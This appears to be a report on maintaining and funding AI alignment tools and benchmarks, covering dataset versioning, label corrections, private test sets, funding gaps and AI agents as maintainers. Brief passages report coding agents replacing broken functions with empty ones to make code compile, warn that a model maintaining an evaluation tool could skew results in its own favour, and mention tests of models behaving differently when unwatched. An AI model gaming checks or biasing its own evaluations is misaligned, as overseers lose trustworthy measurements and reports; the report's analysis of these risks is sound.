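According to Arcadia Impact, Hugging Face's version 4.0.0 update stopped some of the evaluations in Inspect Evals from working. The number and timing match `datasets`, the library that many evaluations use to download their questions, which reached 4.0.0 in July 2025. That version no longer ran loading scripts, the small programs that came with some datasets and arranged the raw files into questions and answers. There was a good reason for the change, because running a stranger's script is a security risk. But evaluations that needed these scripts could no longer load their questions, even though their own code and data had not changed.

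A dataset update that changes an evaluation's results is harder to notice than one that makes the evaluation crash. For example, if an evaluation uses the first 100 questions of a larger dataset and an update reorders the questions, the evaluation still runs, but on different questions. The same model might now score 75% instead of 71%, and researchers could easily mistake the difference for progress.

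Two simple tests would catch many changes of this kind. One calculates a fingerprint of the questions after loading and compares it with a stored one. The other runs the scoring code on a few dozen saved answers with known marks. Neither has to call a model, so both can run after every update. Abbas and colleagues already require a test that an evaluation can still reach its data, which would detect a failed download but not a change in the order of the questions. Maintainers still need to run the full evaluation occasionally, on a model whose weights they have stored, to catch faults elsewhere, such as in how a library formats prompts.

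Authors can also pin each dependency to an exact version. Inspect Evals requires every entry in its register to pin its data and other outside files. Pinning prevents unexpected changes, but old software misses security fixes and eventually won't install on a new version of Python. Someone has to update the pins from time to time and compare scores before and after.

### An 8% correction, worked through

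Suppose a safety benchmark has 500 requests, each labelled "help" or "refuse", and a model's score is the share it handles as labelled. A reviewer finds that 40 of the requests (8%) are harmless but labelled "refuse", including one about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The owner changes the 40 labels to "help" and publishes version 2.

Model A refused 10 of the 40 mislabelled requests and helped with 30. It handled 400 of the other 460 correctly, so it gets 410 points on version 1 and 430 on version 2. Model B refused 5 of the 40, helped with 35, and handled 390 of the 460 correctly.

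| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 86% |
| B | 79% | 85% |

Suppose A's developer published its score before the correction and B's developer tested only on version 2. A table that mixes the two would show A at 82% and B at 85%, so B would appear to lead by three points even though A is ahead on both versions. Because 8% of the labels changed, the correction alone can move a score by up to eight points, and by a different amount for each model. The owner therefore can't convert old scores by adding a fixed number.

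Even A's lead on version 2 is uncertain. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models question by question. If A alone was right on 20 requests and B alone on 15, A leads by one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 3.3 points, so the data don't show which model is better.

The correction could also change whether a model is released. If a company had promised to release only models that score at least 85%, A would fail on version 1 and pass on version 2. Anyone who sets a safety threshold should therefore state which version it applies to.

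In this example, only the labels changed, so the owner can rescore the old answers without rerunning any models, if somebody saved them. If she had reworded the 40 requests, she would have to run the new versions on every model. With 20 models, that would be 800 answers, compared with 10,000 for a complete rerun. Epoch AI found problems with two of FrontierMath's hardest questions in January 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it regraded the saved solutions for the question with a grading fault. For the question with a faulty statement, it reran every model that had scored above 10%.

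Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* records that, after the larger correction in June, Epoch AI kept the old version's page online and calculated new scores for a selection of notable models. This is a sensible compromise because companies may have withdrawn some old models, whose scores then have to stay in the table for version 1.

### Looking after a benchmark

The steps below are in the order an owner should take them. The first three take a day or two before release, and the rest continue for as long as anyone uses the data.

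1. Name an owner. One person or organisation should have the right to change the data and a duty to answer reports about it, with a deputy who has the same access. A doctoral student can hand over this role when she finishes her thesis, but only if somebody has agreed to take it.

2. Number the versions and publish checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character does. Two laboratories can compare theirs to make sure they ran the same test. Every published score should include the version number.

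3. Archive a copy. A research repository such as Zenodo gives each version a permanent identifier. The archive should include the licence, the scoring code and a description of how the authors chose the questions. A dataset that consists only of links needs copies of the linked material where the law allows it.

4. Take error reports in public, or through a private form if the questions are secret. The owner should record each report, the decision and the reason, and release corrections in batches, because every new version makes the old scores harder to use. Epoch AI has also paid people for finding errors. Questions that the best models consistently fail are a good place to start looking, and so are questions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the answer key.

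5. Check for contamination. The owner can put a canary string, a unique random code, in every file so that developers can find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. This works only if developers look for the code and people who copy the data keep it. Outsiders can give a model half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also write new questions to the same specification and compare scores, but this needs many questions. With only 50, a model whose true score is 80% could easily get anything between 69% and 91%.

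6. Set a review date, perhaps once a year. The owner should then estimate how many faulty questions remain by having somebody solve a random sample from the beginning. If the best models fail fewer questions than are probably faulty, the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. It may still be useful for weaker models, or as a quick check that a new testing system works.

7. Publish a deprecation notice with a successor. The notice should follow the six parts that Luccioni and colleagues propose, and should appear wherever people download the data, including known copies. The successor needs its own audit first. OpenAI sent people from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro and then had to retract the advice. If no good replacement exists, it is better for the notice to state that.

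For a benchmark of 500 questions, the annual review might take two weeks if somebody solves 100 of them at 45 minutes each. At $150,000 a year, that is about $6,000 of a maintainer's time. A funder who pays for a new benchmark could add $18,000 to the grant to cover reviews for the following three years.

### Private and open test questions

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination, but it is never complete. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers means sending the questions there, and the benchmark's owner must rely on the company's promise not to train on them. Some developers also get access by agreement. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of the 48 private questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier, with their solutions, before the June correction, while Epoch AI held back the other 20.

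Benchmark maintainers can test whether access to problems has helped a developer's model by withholding some of them from the developer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems in at least one of two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI didn't have (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI did have (11%), which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are small, and the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

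Secrecy makes outside checking much harder. Errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems survived expert review and a second review, and most mathematicians who might have noticed them couldn't see the questions. Making a benchmark public doesn't guarantee a prompt audit. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came a year and a half after the benchmark's public release. But anyone could have done that audit, and anyone who doubts its findings can look at the same problems.

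Private sets also create work for maintainers. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to access them. Each owner restricts access differently, so Inspect Evals has trouble getting results on private questions. A small laboratory may never get the permission that a large one can negotiate.

There are two further reasons to keep safety benchmarks secret. First, some questions contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons, and shouldn't be public whatever the effect on scores. Second, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. A model that has trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse those and still help when somebody words them differently. An inflated score on an ordinary coding test might lead a customer to buy the wrong product, but on a safety test it might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

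Most alignment benchmarks would do best to be partly public. The owner can publish the scoring code, the selection rules and a random sample of the questions, and keep the rest private. Even a small sample can expose a high error rate. If 42% of the questions are faulty, a random dozen would all be sound only about once in 700 tries. The sample has to be random because owners prefer to show their best questions, and its readers must be able to solve the questions. The owner should also let two or three reviewers from other organisations see the private questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults they find. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions gives a running check for contamination. When retiring the benchmark, the owner can publish the private questions too, except for the dangerous ones, so that others can check past scores.

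## Where the comparison with open-source software fails

A benchmark owner who keeps most of her questions secret has good reason to break with open-source practice. Alignment tools also differ from ordinary open-source software in who uses them, who pays for them and how long they stay useful. Research on open source is still relevant, but each of these differences weakens some of the advice people draw from it.

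### Few users, mostly within reach

One supporter counted about 500 public repositories that rely on TransformerLens, while more than 617,000 websites use Tailwind CSS. Donation pages and quadratic funding need many donors, so an interpretability library can expect little from either. It also has fewer people who could take over if its maintainer leaves.

On the other hand, the maintainer could probably speak to most of her heaviest users within a week, which no maintainer of a popular web toolkit could do. Some users already expect to pay. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, has a small budget for grants to others and plans to spend part of it on "shared community infrastructure that we depend on" (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). It hasn't announced how much, but 1% of its guaranteed $108 million would pay seven maintainers for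 a year.

An agreement among a few organisations is fragile, however, because each signature matters. Suppose each of ten laboratories independently has a 90% chance of signing a pledge to fund a maintainer. A pledge that needs all ten succeeds only 35% of the time, while one that needs eight succeeds 93% of the time. If only eight signed, each would pay $18,750 towards a $150,000 salary. But the lower threshold lets two laboratories leave the others to pay, which the stricter pledge was meant to prevent.

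### Funders with more money than time

Research on open source usually assumes that projects lack money, but AI safety as a whole no longer does. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, of which $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

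Tool maintainers have asked for far less:

| Money | Amount | How long it would pay one maintainer at $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens' full request in 2025 | $30,000 | 2.4 months |
| Inspect Evals' appeal in 2025 | $50,000 | 4 months |
| Manifund regrants to shared tools, April 2025 to June 2026 (at least) | $95,000 | 7.6 months |
| Resolution's guaranteed funding | $108 million | 720 years |
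| Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 | $352 million | About 2,350 years |

Resolution's grant pays for a whole research organisation and its computing, so the table doesn't show that the grant is too large. It does show that the field had enough money for the maintainers' requests, yet TransformerLens raised only 60% of its goal. Much of the money for tools came from very few people. Manifund lists one donor who gave $39,503 to Inspect Evals, TransformerLens and SAELens, about two-fifths of the $95,000.

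One explanation is that grant-makers lack time. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for its AI teams, predicts that a new grant-maker would probably move more than $30 million in her first year. If she works 2,000 hours, that is $15,000 an hour. If a $150,000 grant for a maintainer takes 20 hours to investigate, she would normally move $300,000 in that time, so the maintainer's grant has to do twice as much good per dollar as her usual grants to be worth her time.

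A commenter on the post was unconvinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund moves millions with temporary grant-makers. A Coefficient Giving grant-maker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. They may want money from other sources, their extra plans may fall below the funder's standard, or the funder's staff may not have time to reassess them soon. Only the last reason supports the claim that staff time is the limit. Doubling the funder's staff would not get money to a maintainer whose request falls below the standard.

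There could also be a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But Anthony Duong was willing to maintain Inspect and worked on it unpaid for five months, so at least one tool had a willing engineer but no money to pay him. More research grants may make maintainers harder to keep, because research organisations can hire them away. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit norms. Joseph Bloom, who once helped maintain TransformerLens, now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI, according to Manifund.

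Funding is also concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the listed funders' giving in 2025. It projects that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation will provide about nine-tenths of the total in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. If Coefficient Giving decides that upkeep isn't a priority, a maintainer has few other funders to approach.

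Much of this money also depends on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations depends on two AI companies going public. A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink donors' wealth and laboratories' budgets at the same time, so a tool that relies on both has less diversified funding than it appears to have.

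This weakens the advice to look for more sources of small grants. A joint application would use grant-makers' time better. If one organisation asked for $1.5 million a year to employ ten maintainers, and the investigation still took 20 hours, the grant-maker would award $75,000 per hour of work. The $1.5 million is about 0.15% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. But somebody would have to choose which tools the ten people maintain, and a bad choice would affect all of them.

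A maintainer who prefers to apply alone could try funds with mid-sized grants. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI created, typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That range suits a maintainer's salary, but the fund is for research, so she would probably have to include the upkeep in a research project.

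### Tools that expire

If an alignment tool has a short useful life, long-term funding can pay for upkeep that nobody needs any more. Companies still use encryption libraries that are decades old, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified a year and a half after publishing it, and TransformerLens needed a new internal design to keep up with the models people wanted to study.

The amount of grant money at risk depends on how quickly the tool becomes obsolete. Suppose a benchmark has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete by the end of each year, and an evaluation framework has a 10% chance. On average, a three-year grant would buy 1.75 useful years of the benchmark (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) and 2.71 of the framework (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). About 42% of the benchmark money would be spent after the benchmark was obsolete, compared with 10% of the framework money. Three-year grants therefore suit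 frameworks better than benchmarks.

Frameworks should last longer than individual tests because they do jobs that every test needs. When a new model makes the old questions too easy, researchers can write harder ones for the same framework. Inspect has kept gaining users since 2024, while the evaluations written for it have gained and lost popularity. But METR's Vivaria, also a framework, didn't last once others had settled on Inspect.

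A funder can avoid much of this guesswork by funding a team instead of a tool. If a maintainer's contract covers "the interpretability libraries that researchers currently use", she can shift her time from one library to its successor as users switch. She keeps her job, and her knowledge of the field stays useful.

### What laboratories keep private

Public usage figures can miss the largest users. A company may download a package once, store it on an internal server and let hundreds of employees install it from there. It may also build on a private copy that no public index lists. The figures can also overstate use, since an automated testing system may download the same package hundreds of times a week for one user. A funder who ranks tools by downloads could get the order wrong unless she also asks the main laboratories what they run.

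Private copies also change who bears the loss when a public tool lapses. Suppose three laboratories can each repair their own copy for $5,000, while 30 university groups and small nonprofits lose $8,000 each. The total loss is $255,000, of which the laboratories bear about 6%. A maintainer who asked the laboratories to pay only what the lapse would cost them could raise at most $15,000, though her work is worth far more to all users combined. Grant-makers therefore have a stronger reason to pay for maintenance here than when the main users would bear most of the loss.

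The laboratories may have a larger stake in public tools than their spending on repairs suggests. They hire people who learned on these tools, they use outsiders' findings, and some rely on the tools directly. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring what the parts of a model represent, and that its first funding was $2,500 from two regrantors in 2023. But a laboratory whose private version of a tool differs greatly from the public one gains little from public maintenance, and its staff should not count as users of the public tool.

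### When openness does harm

Advocates of open source usually welcome every additional user, but some uses of an evaluation can defeat its purpose. Published questions can enter training data. Developers can also use an automatically scored test to train a model by reinforcement learning, since it already supplies the task, a score that can serve as the reward, and often a safe place to run the model's code. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation tools are "inherently dual-use" and that people could use them to make models better at harmful tasks.

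The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge and was partly funded by $190,000 in Manifund regrants. Researchers use it to test whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, but someone trying to restore the knowledge could use the same questions to measure progress.

Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests that anyone writing a test ask whether they would mind AI companies training on it or trying to raise their scores on it. They might welcome this for a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty. If the test covered very hard mathematics, they would have to decide whether learning what models can do justifies helping companies improve them. The question is harder for a test of whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching, because training on that test could teach good behaviour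 in general or only teach the model to recognise the test.

Secrecy also harms some groups more than others. Withholding Inspect would hardly slow down a large company, which can write its own evaluation framework, but a university group would lose the means to check the company's claims. That is a good reason to publish frameworks and be selective about which questions to release. Wide adoption carries a separate risk, which Abbas and colleagues raise about their own collection. If everyone uses the same tests, everyone shares the same errors and blind spots.

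### AI agents as maintainers

Most research on maintenance assumes that skilled labour is expensive and slow. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case where that was no longer true. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program can run. He thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

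He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, running up to 64 agents at once. One agent translated a file, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms. Sumner estimates that this cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting his own time or the work after the merge. Three engineers at $150,000 each would have cost $450,000.

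Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 older bugs but introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. One regression occurred because a needed step was inside a check. Zig always ran that check, but Rust removed it from the released program. The code looked the same in both languages and worked in testing builds. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already ships it to users but doesn't confirm the number of regressions.

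Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model he used, so he has reasons to present the project favourably. The more important limit for alignment tools is that Bun had an unusually strong test suite, with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The agents needed those tests, because at one stage they made code compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change their instructions. In 2025, by contrast, the automatic tests for Inspect Evals covered only basic functions, and people still had to check by hand that complex evaluations worked. An agent could rewrite such an evaluation and pass every automatic test, but still change the scores.

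Daily maintenance is a different job from a single large translation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, attributes an increase of about 46% to AI.

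Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger proportion of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals reveal only faults that somebody noticed, and a wrong score in an evaluation may go unnoticed for months.

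AI use also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in repositories created since 2022 compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Inspect and Petri would both count as new, though the weaker result for older repositories seems discouraging for maintenance. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and by April 2026 spending on Claude Code had reached $856 a month per developer, or about 7% of a $150,000 salary. A funder could afford that for a maintainer who had time to review the output.

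Public AI research code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed repositories from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents probably don't explain all of the difference.

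Neither Sumner nor He and colleagues studied an alignment tool, but together their findings suggest that agents can probably take over much of the work of adapting a library to new models or replacing an outdated dependency, provided good tests exist. People will still have to decide what the correct result is and whether to trust a change. Their judgment matters more for a tool that tests AI models, because a model that maintains the tool could introduce errors that favour itself or its successors, even if nobody intended it.

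Cheap labour could also weaken the case for sharing a maintainer. In the invented case of ten laboratories, a $150,000 maintainer saved each one $40,000. If agents let each laboratory look after a private copy for $10,000, the shared post would save them only $100,000 in total, which is less than it costs. But if agents also let the shared maintainer do the same job in a quarter of the time, the job would cost $37,500 and sharing would be worthwhile again. Ten private copies would also produce scores that are hard to compare, so a common evaluation framework would still be useful even if code became cheaper.

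### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from open-source software | Carries over? | What it means for alignment tools |
|---|---|---|
| No single user has enough reason to pay for upkeep that helps everyone | Unchanged | Even a few laboratories can each wait for the others |
| Losing one or two people can stop a project | Unchanged | Share release rights and name a successor |
| Review limits a project more than writing code does | Unchanged | Pay for reviewers before buying more agents |
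| Ask companies that use the software to pay | Altered | Negotiate directly with a handful of organisations |
| Look for more funders | Altered | Combine several tools in one application, because grant-makers are short of time |
| Fund maintenance for several years | Altered | Pay a team that can change tools, and give benchmarks shorter terms |
| Use downloads and dependent packages to judge importance | Altered | Ask laboratories what they use privately, and ask outsiders what they would lose |
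| Publish everything | Altered | Publish frameworks, but consider what training on each test would do |
| Avoid complete rewrites | Altered | Consider one if thorough tests already exist |
| Live on small donations from many users | Not at all | There are too few users |
| Endow a single project permanently | Not at all | The tool may be obsolete long before the money runs out |
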